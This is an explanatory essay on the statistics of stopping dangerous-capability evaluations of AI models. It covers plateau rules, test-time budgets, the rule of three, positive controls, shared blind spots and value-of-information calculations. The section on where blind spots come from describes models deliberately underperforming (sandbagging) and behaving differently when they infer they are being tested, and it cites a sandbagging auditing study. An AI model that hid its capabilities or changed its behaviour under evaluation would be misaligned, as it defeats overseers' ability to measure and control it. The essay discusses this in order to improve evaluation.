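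Bayesian optimisation, a method of searching for good settings when each trial takes substantial resources, has stopping rules with guarantees. *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) proves that its rule stops within a chosen distance of the best possible result, with high probability. The proof assumes a particular statistical model of how smoothly results vary across settings. In one of the paper's tests, with six settings to tune, an older rule got close enough to the optimum in 96% of runs when it was given the right parameters for that model. When the parameters were estimated from the trials, it succeeded in only 20% of runs and stopped after about eight of a possible 512 trials. The new rule's success rate fell from 100% to 72%. Prompts and scaffolds are much harder to describe than six numbers, and nobody has a trustworthy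 model of how scores vary across them.

### False plateaus

A new kind of technique can end a plateau at once because its scores come from a different distribution. Suppose 15 prompts for a simple scaffold score between 20% and 30%. A sixteenth prompt has a 1-in-16 chance of setting a new best. If the team instead gives the model a debugger, and scores with a debugger range from 40% to 60%, the next attempt is certain to set a new best. In a case like this, the best score stays nearly flat while the team varies one kind of technique and rises sharply when it moves to another. Project Naptime's jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows with the same GPT-4 Turbo was a rise of this kind, and no one could have predicted it from the earlier scores.

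Noise also produces false plateaus. Suppose a team tests each configuration on 20 tasks, and one with a true success rate of 50% gets lucky and solves 14. A later configuration with a true success rate of 60% has only about a one in eight chance of beating that score, so the team will probably record a real ten-point improvement as another failure. Remeasuring the current best configuration on fresh tasks before counting later attempts as failures would remove most of this problem.

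Sometimes a plateau results from how evaluators run the model. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff, joelbkr recalls that the staff expected the models of the time to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. In the first results, the curve seemed to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 samples, but with more data it kept rising. A single long attempt on these tasks usually plateaus. A simple scaffold that starts several fresh attempts and keeps the best result avoids this, since the agent can see its score as it works. On another benchmark, PostTrainBench, some agents stopped on their own after two to four of their ten available hours, although longer runs tended to score higher.

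### AISI's curves of success against budget

The most thorough evidence on plateaus concerns test-time compute, the amount of computation a model uses while working on a task. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models. They tested models with and without feedback on whether each answer was right, except on the cybersecurity tests, where models always got feedback. Each model made five runs at every task in each feedback condition. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the scaffold summarised earlier work when the model's context filled up. The researchers then plotted the average score the runs had reached by each token count.

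They counted a curve as levelling off if it rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget, or about 0.3 points for that doubling. This is also a patience rule, but its window is the most recent half of the effort so far rather than a fixed number of attempts.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end), in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain between them | Still rising at the largest budget? |
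|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One model of six without feedback, two with it |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
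| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| AISI's short hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | All ten models |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | Three models of five |

The gain of 1.3 points on TerminalBench could be mistaken for a plateau because the budget rose by little more than a third. If each further increase of that proportion added as much, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. The FrontierMath figures are less certain, since the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

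The roughly 8% of AISI's hacking challenges that models solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more were part of a steady increase. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The runs cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Larger budgets also raised AISI's estimate of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best recent models on cyber tasks, this estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

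Older models levelled off sooner. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than most of their successors. AISI and Irregular say that until late 2025 extra budget rarely changed their results, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. A flat curve can mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little of the task left to complete. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

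On HealthBench, which looks like the clearest true plateau, extra tokens were useless in one long run but helped when spread across separate runs. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten runs instead of giving it all to one, the share of tasks that at least one run passed rose from 50% to 78%. This measure counts only the model's best run on each task, so someone would still have to recognise the good answer, and it isn't directly comparable with the average score in the table.

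AISI hopes to set "minimum informative budgets" for its tests, large enough that extra tokens no longer increase a model's reach. Reach is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. This would improve on caps that evaluators choose by habit, since a report could then show that a failure wasn't just due to running out of tokens. AISI is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. But a minimum informative budget would apply only to a particular scaffold and way of dividing the compute, and McFadyen and colleagues used one fairly simple scaffold throughout.

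Irregular's alternative is to choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, which can be well below the budget at which the success rate stops rising. This method also can't be used on a null result, because cost per success is undefined when the model never succeeds.

### Making a plateau rule stronger

A plateau rule is defensible for a narrow claim, such as that further rewording of the prompt, with this scaffold and budget, is bringing little improvement. The attempts are then small variations on one design, and this is the case in which a run without improvement is most informative. The rule is also defensible where stopping too early does little harm, as in training a neural network. It is a poor basis for telling a developer that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

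To support a broader conclusion, a team should first check that the plateau isn't caused by its limited budget. It can give its best few configurations several times as many tokens, and compare one long run with several short runs that use the same total. METR notes in a July 2026 publication that an agent may work differently if it expects to have a day rather than a week, so evaluators should ideally tell it how much time it has. METR also lists "score at practical plateau" among the common ways to report a capability, but warns that this score is undefined if the curve never levels off. In that case, the team should report the curve and say that it was still rising.

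The team should also count kinds of technique rather than attempts. Five rewordings of a prompt count as one kind. If new prompts, new tools, a different scaffold and fine-tuning all fail to improve the result, a lack of variety is a much less plausible explanation. Separate teams that don't share notes would also help, because they are more likely to try different things. This doesn't settle how much effort each kind of technique deserves, but a rule that lets a team stop after trying only one kind is too weak.

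The more attempts a team has already made, the longer it should wait for an improvement before stopping. Under the record model, a run without improvement has a likelihood ratio of 2 if it lasts while the number of attempts doubles, and 10 if it lasts through a tenfold increase. A team whose best score came at attempt 20 would have to continue to attempt 40 for the weaker evidence and to attempt 200 for the stronger. Few teams with a month to work will reach 200 attempts, and a doubling only moves even odds to two to one that nothing is left to find.

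## How much does a failed campaign prove?

A plateau is hard to interpret partly because the team changes its method between attempts. If evaluators instead repeat one fixed method, they can use ordinary statistics to draw firmer conclusions, but only about that method.

### Repeating one method

Suppose a model has the same probability r of succeeding at a task on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, the bound is about

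3/n

If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failures the bound is 1%, because a model with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of 300-attempt tests.

The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered it as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) repeat an older example about contrast agents, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts to it. The rule's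 upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the standard agent, so the result does not show that the new agent is as safe.

Evaluators looking for rare successes have the same difficulty. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 runs would have about a 74% chance of failing 300 runs in a row. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts with it would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

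A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluators believed about r before the test. The simplest choice, Beta(1,1), treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n straight failures it becomes Beta(1, n + 1), which gives an upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as before. But Winkler and colleagues show that other priors that supposedly express ignorance give very different answers when there are no successes. After ten failures, the upper bound can range from almost zero to 24%. Even after 300 failures, the chance that the next 1,000 runs include a success is 77% under Beta(1,1) and 52% under Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice. Evaluators need some outside evidence, such as results from similar models, to turn a run of failures into a probability.

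The runs also have to be independent, and test items often aren't. Benchmark writers tend to write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur suggests dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. If none of them produces a harmful output, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 2% instead of 0.6%.

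### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI's optstop is a program for deciding when to stop repeating a fixed test, using rules set out in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). The main rule stops the runs when the 97% credible interval for the score is narrower than a chosen width, such as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies both to repeats of a single task and to whole groups of tasks. A fallback rule covers scores so noisy that the interval might never become narrow enough. It fits a straight line to the most recent widths and stops the runs when the line is nearly flat, since more runs would then add little precision.

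The width rule is risky when a model keeps failing, because a string of failures narrows the interval quickly and optstop may stop just before the first rare success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, so the real width must be below 0.01 instead of 0.05. It also makes the fallback rule five times stricter.

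Narrowing the interval by a factor of five takes about five times as many failures. In a simple calculation that starts from Beta(1,1) and leaves 1.5% of the probability on each side of the interval, the width reaches 0.05 after about 80 straight failures and 0.01 after about 420. The program's own model is more elaborate, so its stopping points differ somewhat. Even 420 runs are few when success is rare, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 runs would fail all 420 about two-thirds of the time.

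Pilditch tested optstop in nine conditions, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) with low, middling and high performance. Each condition had about 2,000 planned runs, with 200 tasks repeated ten times each. The program completed every run and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, the range mentioned earlier. Scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

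These results don't cover the safeguard for rare successes, because even the weakest model passed about 5% of its tasks. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the factor of five, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. In this test, however, the safeguard applied whenever the estimate fell below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. The estimate of 2.7% at 120 runs is above that default, so optstop might have stopped there under normal settings. Evaluators looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold.

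All these calculations apply only to the method that the evaluators repeated. Suppose a bug cuts off the model's instructions and the team runs the test 10,000 times without a success. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate, which is correct for the model with that bug but provides no information about the model with the bug fixed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical research, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients, but the result of an elicitation campaign depends mostly on how thorough the search was.

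### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

The detection probability q measures that thoroughness. When evaluators repeat a procedure n times independently, Kaur raises the likelihood ratio for a single failure to the nth power:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

As before, q₁ and q₀ are the chances of an apparent success under the worrying and reassuring hypotheses, respectively. Both depend on the procedure as well as the model, so a new scaffold or a stricter grader can change them even if the model stays the same.

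Kaur measures the resulting evidence in bits. One bit halves the odds, two bits quarter them, and so on. Two rows from Kaur's table, with the likelihood ratios added, show how much the type of test matters:

| Procedure | One trial is | n | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Evidence in a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | One prompt | 520 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.38 bits |
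| Adaptive campaign | One campaign | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. In the benchmark row, the worrying hypothesis is that the model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000, and the reassuring one is that it does so half as often. If the worrying hypothesis starts with a probability of 10%, a clean result on all 520 prompts lowers it only to 7.9%. The single failed campaign would lower it from 10% to 1.2%, and a team would need clean results on about 4,400 benchmark prompts to lower it that far.

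A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team tries. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, the prompts are linked, and a mistaken idea of how the model works may make them all fail for the same reason. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting these prompts as separate trials.

Treating linked prompts as independent can make a failed campaign seem like much stronger evidence than it is. The failure of the earlier campaign lowered the probability of the capability from 10% to 4.3%. If that campaign consisted of a hundred linked prompts, an evaluator who treated each one as an independent trial with a 5% chance of success would calculate that all hundred fail only 0.6% of the time when the capability is present. The failure would then appear to lower the probability from 10% to less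 than 0.1%.

Even with a fixed benchmark, it can be unclear whether a result counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can estimate how many prompts lead to a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

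### Positive controls

A team cannot learn q₁ from its own failure, so it needs a positive control, a model that the evaluators already know has the capability. The evaluators run the same campaign on this model, with the same budget and without telling the team which model it is, and see whether the team finds the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures find the capability in them.

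A few successes on controls leave considerable uncertainty about how often campaigns miss a capability. If a team succeeds in all ten campaigns on ten suitable controls, the chance that its next campaign would miss a capability could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is less accurate for so few trials.) With a Beta(1,1) prior, the average estimate of that chance is 1/12, or about 8%. If the new model had a 10% chance of having the capability before the test, a failed campaign lowers this to 2.8% using the 26% miss rate, or 0.9% using the 8% rate.

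Winkler and colleagues argue against putting deliberately pessimistic numbers, such as the upper bound, into a longer calculation. Their example is a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. When they used the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, the baby appeared to have a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%, so the "cautious" number had made the illness look less likely. In the elicitation example the upper bound errs in the safer direction, but a report should still give the best estimate and show the bound separately, so that readers can see how much caution has been added.

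It's also hard to find controls that resemble the model under test. Evaluators usually know that a model has a capability because someone managed to elicit it, so the controls over-represent capabilities that current methods can find. A team's success rate on them will probably overstate its chance of finding a capability in the model under test. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a capability into a model and then hiding it, as in *The Elicitation Game*, although a capability hidden deliberately may be easier or harder to elicit than one that is hidden naturally.

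Kaur also points out that if the new model behaves differently when it infers that someone is evaluating it, and the control does not, the rate measured on the control is too high for the new model. The failed campaign is then weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

The other rate, q₀, is less of a problem when evaluators can check every apparent success. For vaguer harms, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

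### The limit set by a shared blind spot

Under Kaur's formula, five failures of the adaptive campaign in the table provide 15.85 bits of evidence, which divides the odds by about 59,000, but only if the campaigns fail independently. Kaur asks that each campaign carry nothing over from earlier ones and use a different operator or random seed. Two teams can meet these requirements and still use the same scaffold, read the same papers and think of the same tricks. If the first team misses the capability for a reason that also applies to the second, the second failure adds no evidence.

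A small extension of the formula shows what this does to the evidence. Let p be the probability before testing that the model has the capability. If the model has it, let b be the probability that a shared blind spot hides it from every campaign. When there is no blind spot, each campaign finds the capability with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that n campaigns all fail although the capability is present is

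b + (1 − b)(1 − q)ⁿ

More campaigns shrink the second term towards zero but leave b unchanged. If the capability is absent, every campaign fails, assuming that the evaluators discard false successes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the capability after any number of failures therefore stays above

pb/(pb + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, the failures can never bring the odds below b times their starting value. If p is 0.2 and b is 0.05, the floor is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. With q at 0.6, the probability falls as follows:

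| Failed campaigns | Chance of a missed capability, no blind spot | Chance of a missed capability, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 1.2% |

The blind spot matters little in the first campaign, because ordinary bad luck is a much more likely cause of a miss. After five failures, assuming independence makes the risk look almost six times smaller than it is. If the model has the capability despite those failures, there is an 84% chance that the blind spot hid it. Five more campaigns of the same kind would lower the risk only from 1.5% to 1.2%, whereas reducing b from 5% to 1% would lower the floor to 0.25%.

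The same formula appears in cryptography. Security software often needs to know whether a large number is prime, and a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most one time in four. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of error to at most one in 2¹²⁸. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, point out that a memory fault could make the program accept every number. They estimate the chance of such a fault over a month at about one in four trillion. This is more than 2⁸⁰ times the test's theoretical error rate, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

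With police line-ups, more agreement among witnesses can even lower confidence in the suspect's guilt. Gunn and colleagues consider a line-up with a 1% chance of a bias so strong that witnesses nearly always pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, confidence rises with the first three unanimous witnesses but never reaches 95%, then declines because so much agreement is itself a sign of bias. Failed elicitation campaigns don't have this reversal, because a model without the capability fails every time. Further failures eventually stop being useful evidence that the capability is absent, but they never make the capability more likely.

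### A search with dead beacons

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how much a shared cause of failure can matter. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have sent out sound signals under water. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, later had to decide how strongly this silence suggested that the wreckage was not in the area the ships had covered.

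Stone and colleagues estimated that each of the two beacons had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships would have detected at least one with probability 0.92. If the crash either destroyed both or spared both, the probability was 0.72. They gave more weight to the second possibility and settled on 0.77.

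In 2011 searchers found the wreckage of AF 447 within a week, in an area where the ships had already listened thoroughly for its beacons. Investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery and it still produced no signal, so both beacons had probably failed. In hindsight, Stone and colleagues thought they should have calculated the probability that the beacons were dead together with the probability of each location. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains that the silence would then have raised the chance that the beacons were dead as well as lowering the chance that the wreck was nearby. After each failed elicitation campaign, evaluators can likewise re-estimate how likely it is that their methods share a flaw.

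The team also allowed for flaws that it could not identify. Aircraft and ships had searched the surface for almost six days before they found any debris, which seemed surprisingly long. Stone and colleagues assigned a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us", and used that number in a formula with the same form as the one for blind spots. Leaving the estimate out would have meant assuming that this chance was zero, although a subjective estimate like this is easy to criticise.

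### Where blind spots come from

Many blind spots have ordinary causes. Every team may use the same scaffold, and that scaffold may lack a tool the model needs. The campaigns may all run under the same token cap, or rely on a grader that rejects correct answers in an unusual format. Teams also draw on the same published techniques, so they will all miss a capability that depends on a technique nobody has invented yet.

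Training can also cause a campaign to miss a capability. Redwood Research suggests that a model may still avoid harmful tasks after developers have trained it to be helpful in every case, and that a model trained on human demonstrations may copy human methods when its own would work better. On RE-Bench, for example, AI agents worked differently from human experts, checking their scores about eight times as often. If several teams fine-tune a model on examples of how people solve a problem, they may all steer it away from its best strategy.

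A capability would be especially hard to detect if the model underperformed on purpose. Redwood Research notes that such a model might hold back only on the few tasks that matter most strategically. Ordinary training would then be less likely to remove the behaviour, and teams that relied on prompting would all see the same poor performance. Kaur similarly argues that if a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one policy for all tests, everything evaluators observe depends on that policy. This limits the total information they can get, however many results they combine.

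The size of the blind spot depends on which methods the campaigns include. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group of researchers fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second group could not reliably identify the underperformers. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden performance, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. If real sandbagging behaved the same way, one training-based campaign would reduce b far more than another ten rounds of prompting. That is uncertain, because the researchers had trained their models to underperform, and a model that developed the habit by itself might resist differently. Training also improved some of the honest models, so improvement after training does not prove that a model was holding back.

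A team can roughly estimate b from positive controls if it has enough different ones. It could run several campaigns on each control and count the controls whose capability every campaign missed. If there are none, the rule of three applies again, with control models as the trials. Showing that b is below 5% would take about 60 controls, each with a realistically hidden capability, and few evaluators have close to that many. Running 60 campaigns on a single control would not be a substitute, because the results would all depend on how easy that one model's capability is to elicit.

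## When is one more campaign worth its cost?

Failed campaigns never reduce the chance of a missed capability to zero, so a developer eventually has to decide with some risk left. Decision theory suggests paying for more testing only if it would improve the decision by more than it costs.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much running a test before making a decision reduces the expected loss from that decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), worked out what a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant who knows the lowest rival bid. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes three measures of this value, which are the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility and the most that the decision-maker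 should pay. The three agree for anyone who cares only about average losses, the simplest case and the one used here.

A decision-maker with perfect information always picks the right action and loses nothing. *The value of information*, a lecture from Linköping University, shows that the expected value of perfect information therefore equals the expected loss of the best action without it. This expected loss is an upper limit on the value of any real test.

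A test is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. In an example from *Techniques for Engineering Decisions*, a University of Illinois course, an investor plans to buy a high-risk stock and still buys it after an expert who is never wrong predicts that the market will rise. The expert's advice has value only because the forecast might have been unfavorable, in which case the investor would have bought something else.

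If a developer will take the same precautions whatever a campaign finds, the campaign is worth nothing for that decision. It may still help with other decisions, such as which precautions to take or how closely to test the next model.

### A worked example

Take the model from earlier, which has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability. The developer can release it with or without precautions, and the losses are:

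| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Release without precautions | 1,000 | 0 |
| Release with precautions | 0 | 50 |

The unit could be a million dollars or any other amount, because only the ratios matter. The table counts only avoidable losses, so it assigns precautions no cost when they turn out to be needed. It also assumes that precautions work perfectly, though real ones do not.

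If the developer does no testing, releasing the model without precautions has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Taking precautions has an expected loss of 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the developer should take precautions. Perfect information would be worth 45.

Precautions remain the better choice until the probability that the model has the capability falls below about 4.8% (odds of 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20).

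Now suppose the developer can pay 6 for a campaign with a detection probability of 0.6. If the campaign finds the capability, the developer takes precautions and loses nothing. If it doesn't, the probability that the model has the capability drops to 4.3%, just under the break-even point, and the developer releases the model without precautions. The chance that the model has the capability and the campaign misses it is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, so the expected loss is 40. The campaign lowers the expected loss by 5, from 45 to 40, which is less than the 6 it costs.

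Two campaigns are worth running, although that comparison implies that the developer should not test at all. Running a second campaign only if the first fails cuts the chance of a miss to 0.1 × 0.4² = 1.6% and the expected loss to 16. Together the two campaigns are worth 29, and they cost less than 12 on average because the developer sometimes skips the second.

For a plan of up to n campaigns that stops at the first success, and then releases the model if all n fail, the total expected cost is

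1,000 × p(1 − q)ⁿ + c × (F₀ + F₁ + … + Fₙ₋₁)

Here p is the prior probability, q the detection probability and c the cost of a campaign. Fₖ is the chance that the first k campaigns all fail, which is 1 − p + p(1 − q)ᵏ. The results are:

| Campaigns, at most | Expected loss from the decision | Expected cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take precautions) | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 40 | 6 | 46 |
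| 2 | 16 | 11.6 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 22.6 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |

The best plan is to run up to three campaigns, which costs about half as much as taking precautions straight away. If all three fail, the chance of a missed capability is about 0.7%. A fourth campaign would reduce the expected loss by 4.2, which is less than its cost of 6.

### The mistake of looking one step ahead

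A team that considers only the next campaign never starts, because the gain of 5 is less than the cost of 6. It would then incur a cost of 45 instead of 23.5.

The first campaign is worth so little because a failure barely changes the decision. At 4.3%, releasing the model is only slightly better than taking precautions. The first campaign mainly helps by bringing the developer close enough to a confident release that the second matters a great deal.

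The error is even clearer with a slightly weaker campaign. If the detection probability is 0.5, one failure leaves a 5.3% probability that the model has the capability, which is above the break-even point. The developer takes precautions whether the campaign succeeds or fails, so a single campaign is worth nothing. Yet two such campaigns are worth 20, and the best plan is to run up to four, for a total expected cost of 29.

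Looking one step ahead does work once the developer would release the model based on the current evidence. The next campaign is then worth the current probability times q times 1,000. Each failure lowers that probability, so if the next campaign isn't worth its cost, no later one will be either. In the example, the second campaign is worth 25.5 after one failure and the third is worth 10.5 after two, so the team is right to run both and stop before the fourth.

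The mistake is most likely when precautions are the default and someone has to approve each month of testing separately. A manager who asks each time whether one more month could justify dropping the precautions may always get the answer "no", even though three months together could. The manager can avoid this by comparing whole plans before testing starts, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic in a case this simple.

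### When to stop looking for a weed

Ecologists have worked on a similar problem. When surveys stop finding a weed or predator that a programme set out to eradicate, managers must decide when to declare success. Declaring it too early lets any survivors spread again, but continuing to survey after the species is gone wastes money.

Managers often use a rule of thumb to decide when an invasive species has been eradicated. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley, 2023) reports that two years without a detection is a popular rule for animals, and three to five years is common for weeds. These are patience rules, like the ones evaluators apply to plateaus, and they ignore both how good the surveys were and the consequences of being wrong.

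Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, objected to arbitrary thresholds such as 1% or 5% and proposed that managers stop when the expected costs of searching exceed the expected benefits. Their model calculates the chance that the species is still present from two quantities: how likely a survey is to detect it, and how likely it is to persist from one year to the next. The best stopping time then minimises the net expected cost. In the notation of a later study of foxes, the cost of declaring success after d empty years is

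NEC(d) = (d − 1) × Cₘ + P(still present after d empty years) × Cₚ

where Cₘ is the yearly cost of the programme and Cₚ is the cost of a false declaration. The first term grows with every extra year and the second shrinks.

Regan and colleagues found that a simple rule of thumb came close to the exact solution. When they applied their method to a programme against the weed *Helenium amarum*, they found that the actual stopping time was somewhat cautious.

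The study of foxes illustrates the formula. Phillip Island in Australia has a colony of little penguins that draws almost 500,000 paying visitors a year, and foxes were the main reason the island lost its nine other colonies. In *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues (2014) estimated that about 11 foxes remained in June 2012 and asked how long the managers should continue if they never detected another.

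The programme cost AU$160,000 a year, and a false declaration would mean repeating six years of work, at AU$960,000. From these figures, Rout and colleagues found that the best time to stop was after three empty years, at a net expected cost of about AU$620,000. The chance that the programme had succeeded was then only 69%, but stopping was still best because a mistake was fairly cheap to repair. If a false declaration cost 100 times the yearly budget instead of six, the managers should wait up to nine years.

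The same formula gives three campaigns in the elicitation example, with the price of a campaign in place of the yearly cost and 1,000 as the cost of a false declaration. A fixed confidence threshold can do much worse. Ramsey and colleagues give a formula for the detection probability that a search needs in order to raise confidence in absence from a starting value to a target:

required detection probability = (target − start)/(target × (1 − start))

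Starting from 90% confidence, as in the elicitation example, a target of 95% requires a detection probability of 0.53. One campaign at 0.6 is enough, so a developer with a 95% rule would stop after a single failure. That plan has a total cost of 46, which is worse than not testing. A target of 99% requires a detection probability of 0.91, which takes three campaigns. This happens to be the best plan, but the developer could not have worked out from the threshold alone which target to choose.

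Applying a threshold many times also weakens it. Ramsey and colleagues calculate that managers who clear ten zones separately, each at 95% confidence, have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. A developer who cleared a model of ten dangerous capabilities by the same standard would face the same risk, if the errors were independent.

Weeds and foxes differ from capabilities in ways that affect the calculation. A weed's last seeds may die while the managers search, so the passage of time is itself some evidence of absence. Surviving foxes may breed, which makes them easier to detect in later years. A fixed model's capability does neither, so evaluators learn only from the quality of their search. (Outsiders may still discover better techniques while they wait.)

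Rout and colleagues warn that their estimates may be optimistic because trapping and baiting leave behind the wariest foxes, which are harder to detect. Elicitation has nearly the same problem. A capability that three campaigns have missed is more likely to be one that the evaluators all tend to overlook, so a fourth campaign would be worth less than the formula gives.

### Detecting a threshold too late

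The detection probability is fixed in the worked example, but in practice it also depends on how far the model's ability exceeds the level evaluators are watching for. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this relationship for a series of AI systems that become steadily more dangerous.

They place danger on a single scale and define a test sensitivity, r(y), as the rate at which tests detect danger at level y. Evaluators report the highest level that they detect. If a model's true level is y_t and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

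exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

When the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability of missing the capability is e to the power −kx, where x is how far the model has gone past the threshold. With k = 0.5, tests have a 39% chance of detecting a model that is one unit past the threshold and a 78% chance at three units. A campaign may therefore be likely to detect a model that is far past the threshold but unlikely to detect one that has just crossed it.

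Weak tests understate a model's danger level and make evaluators slower to notice when it crosses the threshold. Once models are well up the scale, the reported level falls short of the true one by about 1/k, where k is the tests' sensitivity. In the simplest simulation, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models advance by one unit per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. (The figures fit sensitivities of 2 and 0.5.) On average, the stronger tests detect the crossing half a step late and the weaker ones 1.5 steps late. The weaker tests also have just under a 10% chance of never detecting it.

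Bova and colleagues then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had no money to build harder tests. The weaker tests then have a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether and the stronger ones about a 10% chance, so good tests just below and around the threshold do not make up for poor tests beyond it.

This model cannot determine when to stop testing, because it shows how late a warning might come but leaves out the harm that a dangerous AI model would do during the delay. It also assumes that an AI model always fails tests above its true level, which rules out false positives, and it puts every kind of danger on one scale.

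The simulated sensitivities are illustrations too. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, but concluded that real sensitivities were difficult to infer from them. Someone would first have to calibrate the tests, for example on positive controls.

### What a campaign costs

The price of 6 in the worked example includes staff and computation. METR allowed a few million dollars for its protocol. At AISI's average of around $10 per run, 1,000 attempts at its hacking challenges would cost about $10,000, so staff probably cost more than computation for short tasks. Longer tasks and fine-tuning can change that balance.

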